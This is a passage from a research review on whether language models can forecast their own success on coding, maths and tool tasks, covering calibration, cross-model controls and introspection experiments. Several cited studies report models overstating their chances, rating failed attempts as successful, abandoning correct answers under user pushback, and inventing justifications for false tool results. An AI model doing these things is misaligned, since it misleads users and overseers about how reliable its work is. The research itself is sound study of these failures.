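A model's estimate of its chance of success can help decide which method to use before an attempt, whether to continue during it, and whether to trust the result afterwards. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, collected all three kinds of estimate from coding agents. They call the estimated probability P(IS), for "I succeed", and present it as an extension of Kadavath and colleagues' P(IK) to tasks with many steps.

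In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) showed the model a programming problem and told it not to solve it. They said it might have to solve the problem later, when failure would have very serious consequences, and asked it to reply only with its chance of success as a percentage. They then gave the model the same problem in a separate prompt.

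It is safer to ask for the model's judgement in a separate prompt, because stating it can change what the model does next. Cheng and colleagues saw this when they asked models, before letting them start, whether they needed a tool. *Nudgeability* (2026) inserted a sentence of confidence or doubt at the end of a model's reasoning and found that reasoning models follow such signals without tracking their own competence.

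It is hard to get a reasoning model to forecast its success before it attempts a problem. If the problem is short, the model can work out the whole solution in its hidden chain of thought and then report how sure it is of the answer, which may use as much computation as the attempt itself. Barkan and colleagues therefore set the reasoning budget to zero for their single-step tasks, but the results then describe these models without the reasoning that people normally use them for.

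Another solution is to use tasks that a model can't complete by thinking alone. Kaddour and colleagues let the forecasting model read a project's code but not run or change it. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) instead includes the correct answer in the prompt and has the model estimate how likely its own answer would be to match. This can test how well a model predicts itself, but someone choosing a method doesn't have the answer.

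Both the forecast and the outcome can vary between runs, so it is best to repeat both. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) averaged five forecasts per task and compared the average with the results of 32 attempts. With one attempt per task, luck limits the score of even a perfect forecaster. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of success on half the tasks and 20% on the other half, and forecasts exactly those numbers. Its AUROC over single attempts will average only 0.80, because it will solve some of the hard tasks and fail some of the easy ones.

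### A scoring example

Suppose a model forecasts a 90% chance of success on each of ten tasks and solves six. Its overconfidence, the average forecast minus the success rate, is 30 points. The squared error is 0.1² for each success and 0.9² for each failure, so the Brier score, which is the average squared error, is (6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81)/10, or 0.33.

| Forecasts | Overconfidence | Brier score | AUROC |
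|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on all ten tasks | 30 points | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| 60% on all ten tasks | 0 points | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| 99% on the six solved, 90% on the four failed | 35 points | 0.32 | 1.0 |

*Three imaginary forecasters on the same ten tasks.*

The constant forecast of 60% has the best Brier score but doesn't help identify which tasks will fail. The third model is the most overconfident, yet its forecasts are the most useful to anyone who has seen its past results. That person can accept every task with a forecast above 95% and send the rest elsewhere. You can use past results to correct forecasts that are too high on average, but not to rank tasks that all have the same forecast.

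### Programming tasks with a single step

Barkan and colleagues first tested models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families on BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate, despite being warned about costly mistakes. Most models still did better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve.

Newer and larger models were generally no better at this. Among the Claude models, however, overconfidence fell steadily as general ability rose, and AUROC appeared to improve. Most Claude models still had a lower AUROC than several of the Llama and GPT models.

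### Learning from nine contracts

In a second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine programming contracts, one at a time. A correct solution earned $1 and a wrong one lost $1. For each contract, the model estimated its probability of success and decided whether to accept. It then received the result of any contract it had accepted. The earlier contracts, estimates, decisions and results remained in its context for the next offer.

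The researchers used 271 tasks that all the tested models had solved and 193 that none had solved. Each series had nine tasks, and they built one series for each of the 512 possible patterns of solvable and unsolvable tasks, so that each contract had an even chance of being solvable. They used slightly modified series for GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out later.

If a model accepts a share a of the solvable contracts and a share b of the unsolvable ones, its expected profit per contract is (a − b)/2 dollars. Accepting everything or declining at random earns nothing on average. Perfect choices earn 50 cents per contract, and accepting 80% of the solvable contracts and 40% of the unsolvable ones earns 20 cents.

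GPT-4.1 kept accepting contracts at almost the same rate, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting about half of them by the fifth contract, the ideal rate, and its profit rose. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more by the end. But these models' AUROC improved only slightly, and every model's average forecast stayed above 50% even though it could solve only half of the tasks.

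The formula explains how profit could rise while discrimination hardly changed. The models that improved could already rank the contracts to some extent, but had been accepting too many of them. With experience, they became more selective. This is encouraging for choosing methods, because it suggests that a record of past results can make up for some overconfidence. Doing this may be harder on ordinary tasks, since the experiment left out every task that some models solved and others failed.

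In nearly all its decisions, each model accepted contracts above a certain forecast and declined those below it. Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models decide roughly rationally given their own estimates, and that inaccurate estimates cause their poor decisions. This seems to conflict with the knowing-doing gap in tool use, but here the models wrote their percentage and decision on the same line, which makes agreement much easier. The prompt also told the models to decline any contract they weren't confident about, so some of the measured caution may come from that instruction.

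### Forecasts during a long task

Barkan and colleagues expected forecasts to improve as a model learned more about a task. To test this, they ran ten OpenAI and Claude models on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which asks an agent to fix reported problems in real software projects. The agent could make up to 70 tool calls. After each call it forecast whether it would succeed, and it gave a final forecast after submitting its solution.

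The expectation was wrong for most models. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. For four of the ten models, the AUROC was significantly higher at the end than after the first call. The Sonnet models' AUROC rose at first and then fell below its starting point, because their confidence rose quickly on tasks they would solve, and their confidence on tasks they would fail slowly caught up. The four models that reasoned before acting did no better than the others.

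Kaddour and colleagues studied 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of the same kind. A separate copy of the model that had done the work made the forecasts. This copy was given the project before the attempt, the unfinished run at three points, or the finished code change.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average forecast a quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
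| Average forecast three quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| Average forecast afterwards | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| AUROC before the attempt | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC three quarters of the way through | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| AUROC afterwards | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |

*Forecasts on 100 coding tasks, from Kaddour and colleagues.*

Here confidence fell during the run, whereas the Sonnet models' confidence had risen. This may be because Barkan and colleagues asked the model doing the work, while Kaddour and colleagues asked a reviewer and told it to look for signs of confusion. The drop in confidence was of little use for GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5, because it was about as large on successful runs as on failed ones. Claude Opus 4.5 ended up underconfident on average, and its forecasts still barely beat chance.

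All three models' estimates had a higher AUROC before the attempt than afterwards, but this is weak evidence of a real difference. With only 100 tasks, the 95% intervals for GPT-5.2-Codex overlap widely, at 0.50 to 0.75 before the attempt and 0.46 to 0.70 after. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that seeing a plausible-looking solution raises the model's estimate of success. An example from Suvarna and colleagues is consistent with this explanation. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, estimated an 18% chance of solving one task and then solved it in 1 of 32 attempts. When it reviewed those attempts, it rated 31 of them as successful.

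Asking the reviewer to look for bugs lowered overconfidence by up to 15 points. For GPT-5.2-Codex, confidence fell almost equally on correct and incorrect solutions, so the new prompt lowered the forecasts without making them more informative. Fitting a curve from stated confidence to observed success worked better, cutting the average calibration error of the ordinary review from 0.42 to 0.01. Such a curve preserves the order of the forecasts, so the AUROC stayed at 0.58.

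*Last Step Matters* (2026) found that early uncertainty cannot predict failure in long tasks. The pattern was the same for three ways of asking, some about the value of the next step and others about the final answer. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) argues that the final outcome is the only sound target for forecasts, because several different next steps may all lead to a solution. It also warns against pooling forecasts from different tasks and stages of a run. For example, if failing runs tend to last longer, a model that lowers its forecast after every step will get a good pooled AUROC even if it cannot tell which runs will fail.

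### Confidence in finished work

Rabanser and colleagues asked the agent for its confidence only after each task, when it could look back over the whole run. Recent models were noticeably better calibrated than earlier ones, and the Claude models were the best calibrated on both benchmarks. On GAIA, Claude Opus 4.7 was consistently underconfident.

Discrimination, the ability to tell which answers are wrong, has generally improved in recent models on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Models have still become better at estimating how often they succeed on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the simulated customer's replies in τ-bench may give the agent useful clues, while the open web used in GAIA is less predictable.

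The improvement on τ-bench is uncertain. According to the paper's appendix, all the agents were severely overconfident on that benchmark, and most models' confidence did not predict whether they were right. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 showed a modest ability to pick out their successes. The sample is also small, at 26 different tasks.

Errors in a benchmark can also make an agent look overconfident. If the answer key marks a correct answer as wrong, an agent that was confident in that answer gets a worse calibration score. When Rabanser and colleagues removed the 24 faulty airline tasks, calibration was among the measures that improved most.

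### Small and large models on terminal tasks

Suvarna and colleagues compared two 9-billion-parameter models, Qwen3.5-9B and Tmax-9B, with the much larger GLM-5.2. The models used a computer's command line to do tasks such as configuring a system or repairing a program. TBLite, the easier set, had 100 tasks, and Terminal-Bench 2.1 had 89. Each model made its forecasts from the task description alone.

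| Model | TBLite, forecast | TBLite, actual | Terminal-Bench 2.1, forecast | Terminal-Bench 2.1, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 86 | 73 | 77 | 62 |
| Tmax-9B | 77 | 55 | 56 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80 | 42 | 63 | 22 |

*Average forecast and success rate in per cent. The forecasts are the success rates plus the overconfidence that Suvarna and colleagues reported.*

Overconfidence on TBLite was 13 points for GLM-5.2, 22 for Tmax-9B and 38 for Qwen3.5-9B. On the harder set it was 15, 24 and 41. All three models lowered their forecasts on the harder set, but by less than their success rates fell.

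Some individual forecasts had very large errors that don't show in the averages. Qwen3.5-9B forecast an 88% chance of success on a task that it failed in all 32 attempts. GLM-5.2 made the same forecast for that task and solved it in 26 of 32 attempts (81%).

On TBLite, the larger model, GLM-5.2, had a Brier score of 0.21, clearly better than about 0.30 for Tmax-9B and 0.40 for Qwen3.5-9B. But all three models did worse than if their average success rate had been forecast for every task, which would have scored 0.20, 0.25 and 0.24 respectively.

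To isolate the effect of overconfidence, we can subtract a model's average overconfidence from all its forecasts, which lowers its Brier score by the square of that average. The scores become about 0.19, 0.25 and 0.26, almost the same as those of the constant forecasts. So even after this correction, varying the forecast from task to task added little or no accuracy. The forecasts may still have ranked the tasks usefully, but Suvarna and colleagues do not report AUROC, which would measure this.

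### Rating a whole type of task

A simpler approach would be to ask a model once how good it is at a type of task. Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues tested this in *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025), using GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The models had to predict a yes-or-no fact about each row of a table, such as whether a patient has diabetes. Beforehand, each model read a description of the dataset and the fact to be predicted, then rated its own skill in three ways, including a score from 1 to 5.

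The three smaller models' ratings had no correlation with how well they did, while GPT-4o's were moderately informative. For every model, the spread of its predictions predicted performance better than its ratings did. A model that gave nearly the same probability for every row usually did badly. The spread explained about 60% of the variation in GPT-4o's performance across the 31 datasets and 27% of the variation in Llama's, and it can be measured without knowing any correct answers.

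Broad ratings may fail partly because a model's skill varies so much within a subject. When Ren and colleagues had the models predict other columns of the same tables, only 19% of the variation in GPT-4o-mini's performance was between datasets, and the rest was between columns of the same dataset. A correct rating for "medical records" would therefore be a poor guide to how well the model predicts a particular condition.

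*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports a similar result for models' forecasts of their own behaviour. The correlation between forecast and actual behaviour was 0.04 when the model was given only an abstract description of the test, 0.19 when it was also given its measured history, and 0.24 when it was given the exact questions. Asking about the specific problem is therefore better than asking about the type of problem, though the forecasts are still not very accurate.

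### One forecast for each method

Nearly all of these studies ask for one estimate of success per task, but choosing a method requires an estimate for each method. *Blind Spots* tells the model only that it will work in a terminal environment. Qwen3.5-9B scored 43% on TBLite with the scaffold used in the main experiments and 25% with another, OpenHands, so no single forecast could be right for both.

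Sun and colleagues did specify a method, asking models how confident they were that they could answer without tools. They converted this confidence into a score for needing a tool, so 30% confidence became a need of 0.7. The conversion assumes that a tool helps whenever the model is likely to fail alone, which was not true of Llama 3.2 3B and its calculator.

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Predict Failure Risk*, tested how useful a single estimate of the model's chance of success can be. They had the open model gpt-oss-120b attempt 4,181 competition mathematics problems once with each of four methods. It answered directly, corrected its own work repeatedly, divided the work between a planner, an executor and a reviewer, or had several agents deliberate until they approved an answer.

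The model was good at predicting whether its direct answer would be right. When asked before answering, it had an AUROC of 0.859 on a test set of 423 problems, although only 329 of the predictions were usable. When asked after answering, it had an AUROC of 0.885 on nearly the full set. Both scores are much higher than those on coding tasks, perhaps because the mathematics problems ranged from easy to very hard.

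The same number was a poor guide to which method using more compute would help. Yang and colleagues ranked all the problems by the model's doubt about its direct answer and measured average precision, which is high when the problems being sought are near the top of the list. For the 8.8% of problems that the three-role method solved after both methods using less compute had failed, this ranking scored 0.17, against about 0.09 for a random ranking. For the 4.2% that only the deliberating agents solved, it scored 0.10, against about 0.04. Strong doubt may mean that a better method would solve the problem, or that no method would.

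Yang and colleagues then used the forecasts to choose between the two methods that needed the least computation. The model answered directly if it forecast at least a 70% chance of success and otherwise corrected its own work. They also asked the model to name one of the four methods or decline the problem.

| Policy | Solved | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Always answer directly | 56.3% | 18,200 |
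| Choose by forecast between direct answer and self-correction | 78.0% | 45,000 |
| Always self-correct | 78.5% | 47,600 |
| Model names a method | 73.8% | 71,300 |
| Model names a method after seeing typical costs | 78.3% | 88,600 |
| Always use planner, executor and reviewer | 84.9% | 401,900 |
| Always deliberate | 88.9% | 622,100 |

*Results on 423 test problems, from Yang and colleagues.*

The researchers point out that choosing by forecast used fewer tokens than letting the model name a method. But compared with always self-correcting, choosing by forecast saved only about 5% of the tokens and solved two fewer problems. A random mixture of the two methods that used the fewest tokens, with the same average token use, would have solved about 76.5% of the problems, so the forecasts added roughly 1.5 percentage points. The forecasts therefore helped very little here despite their AUROC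 of 0.859, probably because the problems on which the model was confident also took few tokens to self-correct.

None of these experiments asked the model to forecast its chance of success with each method separately. According to Liu and colleagues, there has been limited work on how models allocate resources and use tools. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) comes close to asking for such forecasts. It asks a model for an immediate judgement on an ethical dilemma, then asks it to forecast its judgement after step-by-step reasoning, and compares the forecast with the judgement it actually reaches. But the model forecasts which action it will favour, rather than its chance of success, and the dilemmas have no correct answer.

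The same design could test forecasts for text and code. A researcher would ask about each method in a separate prompt, without letting the model attempt the problem, and then run both methods. The important comparison is between the forecast gain from code and the measured gain. Measuring the gain on one problem takes many runs, but the researcher could group problems by forecast gain and average the results. For example, with 200 problems that have a forecast gain of about 15 points, and actual success rates near 70% for text and 85% for code, running each method once per problem would measure the average gain with a standard error of about 4 points.

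## Checking whether the forecast draws on self-knowledge

A model may forecast that it will fail a problem because of something particular to itself, or because most models fail problems of that kind. The forecast looks the same in both cases. Privileged self-knowledge, or privileged access, is information a model has about itself that an outside observer with the same evidence would lack. The usual test is to have a second model forecast the first model's results.

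### The cross-model control

Suppose model A forecasts its own results with an AUROC of 0.80. Model B then receives the same problems and the same record of A's past results, and forecasts how A will do. If B also scores 0.80, A's forecasts give no sign of privileged self-knowledge. If B scores only 0.70, A may have some, or it may simply be the better forecaster. To separate these explanations, both models also have to forecast B's results. If F(A, B) is the score of A's forecasts of B's results, the average self-advantage is

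½[F(A, A) − F(B, A)] + ½[F(B, B) − F(A, B)].

A's general forecasting skill raises F(A, A) and F(A, B) equally, so it cancels out of the self-advantage. For example, if A scores 0.80 when forecasting either model and B scores 0.70 when forecasting either model, the self-advantage is zero.

A positive result is harder to interpret. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that a model may predict itself better than another model does because their training data differed, without any introspection. This hardly matters for choosing a method, since the model's forecast of itself would still be more accurate.

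A model's forecast can be useful even if the model has no advantage in predicting itself, because general knowledge of difficulty is enough when most models find the same problems hard. That knowledge fails where one model's abilities are unusual. For example, Chen, Jhamtani and colleagues found that on Game 24, o1-preview did better with code and GPT-4o with text. A forecaster that expects strong models to do better with code on such puzzles would choose correctly for o1-preview and wrongly for GPT-4o. GPT-4o will make the same mistake about itself if its forecasts rest on that expectation.

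### Qwen and Llama as each other's forecasters

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, applied the control to Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B. They trained each model to predict whether its own answers to MMLU questions were right, and separately whether the other model's were. They used roughly 10,000 questions for training and about 3,500 for testing. They gave the forecaster both the question and the answer in one condition, and only the question in the other.

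| Forecaster | Qwen's results, answer hidden | Llama's results, answer hidden | Qwen's results, answer shown | Llama's results, answer shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.763 | 0.753 | 0.838 | 0.875 |
| Llama3-70B | 0.732 | 0.747 | 0.784 | 0.788 |

*AUROC of the trained forecasts, from Xiao and colleagues.*

When shown the answer, Qwen predicted Llama's results better than Llama did, and better than it predicted its own. Xiao and colleagues attribute Qwen's lead to its greater knowledge of the subject. A forecaster that knows the right answer can check the other model's work, but it is unlikely to notice mistakes that come from its own false beliefs. If the answer is hidden, the forecaster can't check it and has only the question and what it learned in training about the model's record. A model choosing a method before it starts is in the same position.

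With the answer hidden, the average self-advantage is 1.3 points of AUROC. For two pairs of smaller models, it is 0.5 points (Qwen2.5-7B with Qwen3-8B) and 0.9 points (Qwen2.5-7B with Llama 3.1 8B). These differences could be due to chance and would not matter much even if they were real.

Xiao and colleagues rely mainly on accuracy, which is less informative here than AUROC. Without seeing the answers, Llama predicted its own results with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's results with 78.2% accuracy. But Llama answers 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly, so always predicting success would have been about as accurate. The AUROC shows that both models' forecasts did contain information, in nearly equal amounts.

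Training might have hidden some self-knowledge, so the researchers also compared five smaller models without training them. Qwen3-8B was the best forecaster for all five, including itself. In another experiment, they trained Qwen3-8B on the records of eight models, including its own. When shown its answers, it predicted its own correctness with an AUROC of 0.867, compared with 0.835 after training on its own record alone. If success depended mainly on something peculiar to each model, the other models' records would be of little help.

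### Questions on which models disagree

The control is weak when two models succeed and fail on mostly the same questions. Model B can then forecast A's results well by judging whether B itself would succeed, and any self-knowledge A has will barely show in the scores. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) reports that pairs of models had the same outcome on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems.

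Instead of using stated forecasts, the researchers trained probes, which are classifiers that read a model's activations. Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each read a question, and the probes used their activations to predict whether one of the models would answer correctly. A probe on the activations of the model being predicted had no consistent advantage over the best probe on another model's activations. The researchers then scored the same probes only on questions where one model had succeeded and the other had failed.

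Among those questions, the model's own activations gave better predictions for the factual ones. The advantage was at most 3.4 AUROC points when averaged over layers, and reached 8.1 points at the best layer. It was near zero in the early layers and grew in the later ones, which Ashuach and colleagues take as a sign that it comes from the model's attempt to retrieve the fact. They found no consistent advantage in mathematics, and suggest that a problem's difficulty there depends on its structure, which any model can detect.

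The factual advantage is probably exaggerated. Suppose the outside probe has partly learned to detect whether its own model will succeed. This helps over the full test set, because the models usually succeed or fail on the same questions, but it always misleads the probe on the selected questions, where one model succeeds and the other fails. For this to happen, there must still be some information specific to each model, but the selected questions make it look more useful than it would be on an ordinary mix of questions.

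The study did not cover coding. Its results suggest that self-knowledge is more likely to help a model decide whether to look up a fact than judge whether it can do a calculation unaided. Even for facts, the model may not use the information that a probe finds, as with the probes for tool necessity.

### Self-descriptions and AI agents in general

*Strangers to Themselves* tests broader forecasts of how often a model will behave in a certain way under different conditions. One of its nine evaluations measures, for each MMLU subject, how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user pushes back. The model forecasts these rates, and the score is the correlation between the forecast and measured rates. The study covers nine models from six companies, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it ran both with and without reasoning.

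A model forecast its own behaviour best when it saw the exact test questions, reaching the correlation of +0.24 mentioned earlier. Asking it about "capable AI agents in general" instead gave +0.28, and averaging other models' answers about themselves gave +0.35. Given the model's past results, Claude Sonnet 4 forecast the model's behaviour with a correlation of +0.28, compared with +0.19 for the model itself given the same record.

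The comparison between +0.35 and +0.24 overstates how much other models know, because the first figure comes from an average of many answers and the second from single answers. If ten forecasts each have a correlation of 0.25 with the truth and 0.5 with one another, their average has a correlation of about 0.34 with the truth. Averaging could therefore account for nearly all of the difference. A fairer comparison is between how well one model's answers fit its own behaviour and how well they fit other models' behaviour. Those correlations were +0.27 and +0.25, a self-advantage of only +0.02.

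The capability evaluation, which measures how well a model does in different subjects, is the closest to choosing a method. Only about 4% of the reliably measurable variation in its results was specific to the model. Other models' average results predicted a model's strong and weak subjects with a correlation of +0.83, compared with +0.43 for the model's own forecasts. Other models' scores are therefore a better guide to which subjects a new model will do badly in than its own forecasts are. But with so little variation specific to each model, this evaluation could hardly have revealed self-knowledge.

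Two customer service evaluations are a better test of whether forecasts draw on self-knowledge, because the models' behavior differed much more. Models' forecasts about themselves had correlations of +0.11 and +0.22, better than the −0.09 and +0.02 for their forecasts about AI agents in general. Averaged answers from other models did about as well, at +0.24 and +0.21. The models saw only the opening of each task, so the correlations may be weak partly because long interactions are hard to forecast.

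Asking models about themselves, rather than about AI agents in general, clearly lowered the rates of harmful behaviour they forecast and raised the capability scores they forecast. This fits the overconfidence found in forecasts of success. Larger models did not have detectably better self-knowledge, but the estimates are too uncertain to rule out a modest improvement.

### Predicting one's own answers

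In the best-known positive result, from the earlier paper *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and trained a second model on the first one's behaviour to make the same predictions. The first model predicted itself more accurately than the second did. Ashuach and colleagues note that this advantage was often limited to simple settings and did not consistently extend to unfamiliar tasks.

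Later studies using similar comparisons have produced conflicting results. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to judge claims about how they or the other model would behave. After the same training, neither model judged claims about itself better than the other model did. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's own explanation of its answer was more useful for predicting its behaviour than an explanation from another model that had given the same answer, even if the other model was stronger. Some of that advantage may come from the model's access to its own chain of thought, but the advantage also appeared in Gemma 3 models, which do not reason before answering.

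*Me, Myself, and π* tested models without special training. In one task, models had to predict a particular word, such as the second or third, of their own response to an open-ended question, without reasoning first. Llama 3.3 70B did best, with 60.4% correct, and GPT-4o scored 55.8%. In the ethical dilemma task described earlier, the researchers had the model reason through each dilemma ten times and averaged the probabilities it gave to the two possible actions. GPT-5.2's forecast was closer to this average than its immediate judgement was, so the model was not just repeating its first reaction.

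Across the tasks, models generally predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). This comparison is less strict than Binder and colleagues', because the other models had not been trained on the target's behaviour. The researchers had also kept only dilemmas on which three models disagreed strongly, which makes it harder for any model to predict another. A model can also predict its next word by starting to compute its answer. That is a form of access to its own behaviour, but a model can predict exactly what it will write without being able to predict whether the answer is correct.

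In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) used the Second Chance Game to test whether a model can predict its own answer and act on that prediction. The prompt repeats a question the model has already answered, claims that the answer was wrong and asks for a different one. It doesn't show the earlier answer, so the model has to predict that answer to avoid it. Ackerman compared how often the model changed its answer in the game with how often it did so when told only that its response had been "lost in transmission".

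Many models changed their answers more often when told they had been wrong, but the increase was at most about half of what was possible. Ackerman checked whether the models were guessing at random, picking implausible options or adding noise. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini had results on both question sets that none of these strategies could explain.

### Answering or delegating

Ackerman's other test is closer to a choice of method. In the Delegate Game, the model can answer a question itself or pass it to a teammate whose past results it has seen. A model that can tell which questions it would get wrong should pass those to the teammate. Ackerman had already recorded how each model did on the same questions, which came from GPQA and a set of short factual questions.

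The analysis controlled for visible signs of difficulty, including topic, question length and, for GPQA, human ratings. Many models still delegated more often on questions they had previously got wrong, but the partial correlation never exceeded 0.3 across 17 model configurations and four sets of questions. A second measure used the model's uncertainty, calculated from the probabilities it had given to the answer options, instead of whether it had answered correctly. The best model reached nearly 0.5 on this measure. Newer models generally did better.

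These results show that models can act on some information about their chances of success without being asked for a number. They are weaker evidence that this information is private to the model, because another model might notice signs of difficulty that Ackerman's controls did not capture. A cross-model comparison would test for that.

The models also relied on misleading cues. Nearly 30% of the visible features that predicted delegation were signs of questions the models were better at. Several models delegated more often when the answer was a number, although they did better than average on such questions. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the team's accuracy above that of the better team member working alone, by 5.4 points on GPQA and 8.6 on the factual questions. For the other models, always using the better team member would have worked at least as well, just as always using the best fixed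 method often beats self-routing.

### Detecting a planted state

Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether a model has access to its own internal state by changing that state. Lindsey recorded Claude's activations when the prompt asked about a word such as "dust", then subtracted the average activations for other words to get a pattern for that word. Lindsey then added this pattern to the model's activations while asking whether it noticed an injected thought. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the word and then identified the word correctly.

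Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength, and gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. The injections did not make it more likely to answer "yes" to unrelated questions. Its reports therefore depended on its internal state at least some of the time. This is better evidence of access to that state than a correct self-description, which a model can have learned in training. Lindsey gives the example of a model that correctly describes itself as a transformer because it was trained to. A model could likewise learn that language models are bad at long multiplication, and correctly forecast its own failure without examining its internal state.

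In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) question what models detect when they report that a concept has been injected into their activations. They added trials that used the prompt to push the model towards a concept, without altering its activations. Four open models often reported injections in these trials too, even when instructed to tell the two apart. The models may have been detecting that something was unusual, without recognising a change to their internal state. The researchers could not run this test on the Claude models. They also re-examined experiments in which models predicted labels derived from their own activations, and found that simple classifiers using only the input text did as well.

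Singh and colleagues argue that real introspection requires a model to represent its own states, not just be affected by them. Someone choosing a method doesn't need to settle that question, because an accurate forecast is useful whatever internal signal it comes from. The more serious limitation is that detecting an unexpected pattern for "dust" is very different from estimating how often one's own programs work.

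### What carries over to choosing a method

A model's success rate with code depends on thousands of tokens it has not yet written, on what the interpreter returns, and on how both vary between runs. By contrast, a planted pattern is already in the activations when the model answers a question about it, and the next word is the result of the model's current computation. *Strangers to Themselves* offers a similar explanation for its results: a property of one response is present in the computation that produces it, but no single computation contains a rate across many situations. A model can still learn to associate features of a problem with its past success, but another model with the same record could learn the same association.

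The abilities also do not always occur together. Different models did best in Ackerman's two games, and in *Me, Myself, and π*, a high score on one task did not reliably go with high scores on the others. The positive results on planted states and predicted words therefore give little reason to trust a forecast about code. The studies by Xiao and colleagues and by Ashuach and colleagues are more relevant because they concern whether answers are correct, and they find at most a small self-advantage. Until someone tests forecasts for separate methods, it is reasonable to assume that a comparable model with access to the same record could forecast a model's success about as well as the model itself could, so the forecaster need not be the model that will do the work.

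Researchers could test this for text and code by having two models each forecast how much code would help itself and the other, then calculating the self-advantage from the measured gains. The test should include problems on which code helps one model and hurts the other, because general knowledge alone cannot produce the right forecast for both.

None of these studies directly tests whether a model can forecast how consistent its results will be over repeated runs. The ethical dilemmas come close, but the models forecast the average of ten judgements, not how much they would vary. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) studied temperature, a setting that affects this variation. Models wrote a sentence and judged whether their own temperature was high or low, and other models then judged it from the same prompt and sentence. According to *In-Context Neurofeedback*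 (2026), the models judged their own temperature no better than other models did, and usually reported a high temperature after writing a "crazy" sentence, whatever the setting. This is unsurprising, because the software applies the temperature after the model has computed its probabilities, so the model can infer the setting only from the text. Consistency might be easier to forecast, because the model's probabilities do reflect whether two ways of starting an answer are nearly tied.

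The studies also do not test whether a model can judge how reliable its tools are. Self-knowledge could help with part of that task, such as forecasting whether the model will write a valid call or copy the result correctly. But it cannot reveal that a calculator has started returning wrong results, because that fault lies outside the model. The model has to detect it from the results, which an outside observer can also see.

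## Testing whether the model notices when a tool is wrong

When a model writes a program to solve a problem, three things can go wrong. In the multiplication from the beginning, 48,371,926 × 70,355,184 = 3,403,215,754,164,384, the program may crash, perhaps because of a missing bracket, and the interpreter then returns an error message. The program may also run but contain the wrong numbers, for example because the model swapped two digits when it copied the second one, and the interpreter then returns the exact product of those numbers. Or the program may be right but the interpreter may return a false value, such as a number that is 10% too high.

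If the program crashes, the model should repair it. If the program solves the wrong problem, the model has to check it against the original one, since running it again will give the same result. If the interpreter is faulty, rewriting a correct program may not help, and the model has to find the answer another way or report the fault. In this last case, called a silent tool failure, the tool returns a wrong result in the normal format with no error message.

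A model can catch some false values without repeating the calculation. The product above has to end in 4, because 6 × 4 = 24, and be near 3.4 quadrillion, roughly 48 million times 70 million. A result of 3.7 quadrillion should therefore look suspicious.

### A broken calculator

Researchers test this by replacing a tool's result with a false one and comparing the model's answer with the one it gives without the tool. In *Tools Fail*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) did this with a calculator. They trace bad results to a faulty input, missing context or a fault in the tool itself, and note that errors with code interpreters come mostly from the input, such as the program the model wrote. False values from a real interpreter should therefore be rare. Silent failures are more common with web search and with language models used as tools.

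The researchers generated 300 equations such as 9 × (20 + 7) and falsified the calculator's results by changing a digit, shifting the magnitude or reversing the sign. For (2 + 3) × 5, the prompt might give the result as 21, 205 or −25 instead of 25. Accuracy fell as much as 47% below what the models achieved without a calculator. The models often copied the false result and made up a justification for it.

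A short warning that the tool could be wrong helped some models a lot. It raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 46% to 81% when the model reasoned in words before answering. Gemini 1.5, which already scored 93% without the warning, rose to 95%.

In a second test, the models only had to accept or reject each result, and half of the results were correct. GPT-4 judged 92% of all the results correctly without a warning. The larger models rejected most false results even for equations they could not solve, so noticing an error can take less skill than finding the answer. The smaller models, once warned, also rejected many correct results. All the models missed far more errors when the true answer was above a million, the range where a calculator is most useful.

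### Search, sub-agents and code

In that experiment, the prompt already contained the calculator's result. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, had 14 models call the tools themselves. The models answered 418 factual questions using web search, summarised documents that a sub-agent (a second language model) read for them, and solved 300 arithmetic problems using a code executor. The researchers altered what the tools returned and measured the adoption rate, the share of runs in which the false content reached the final answer, and the override rate, the adoption rate on items that the model usually gets right without the tool.

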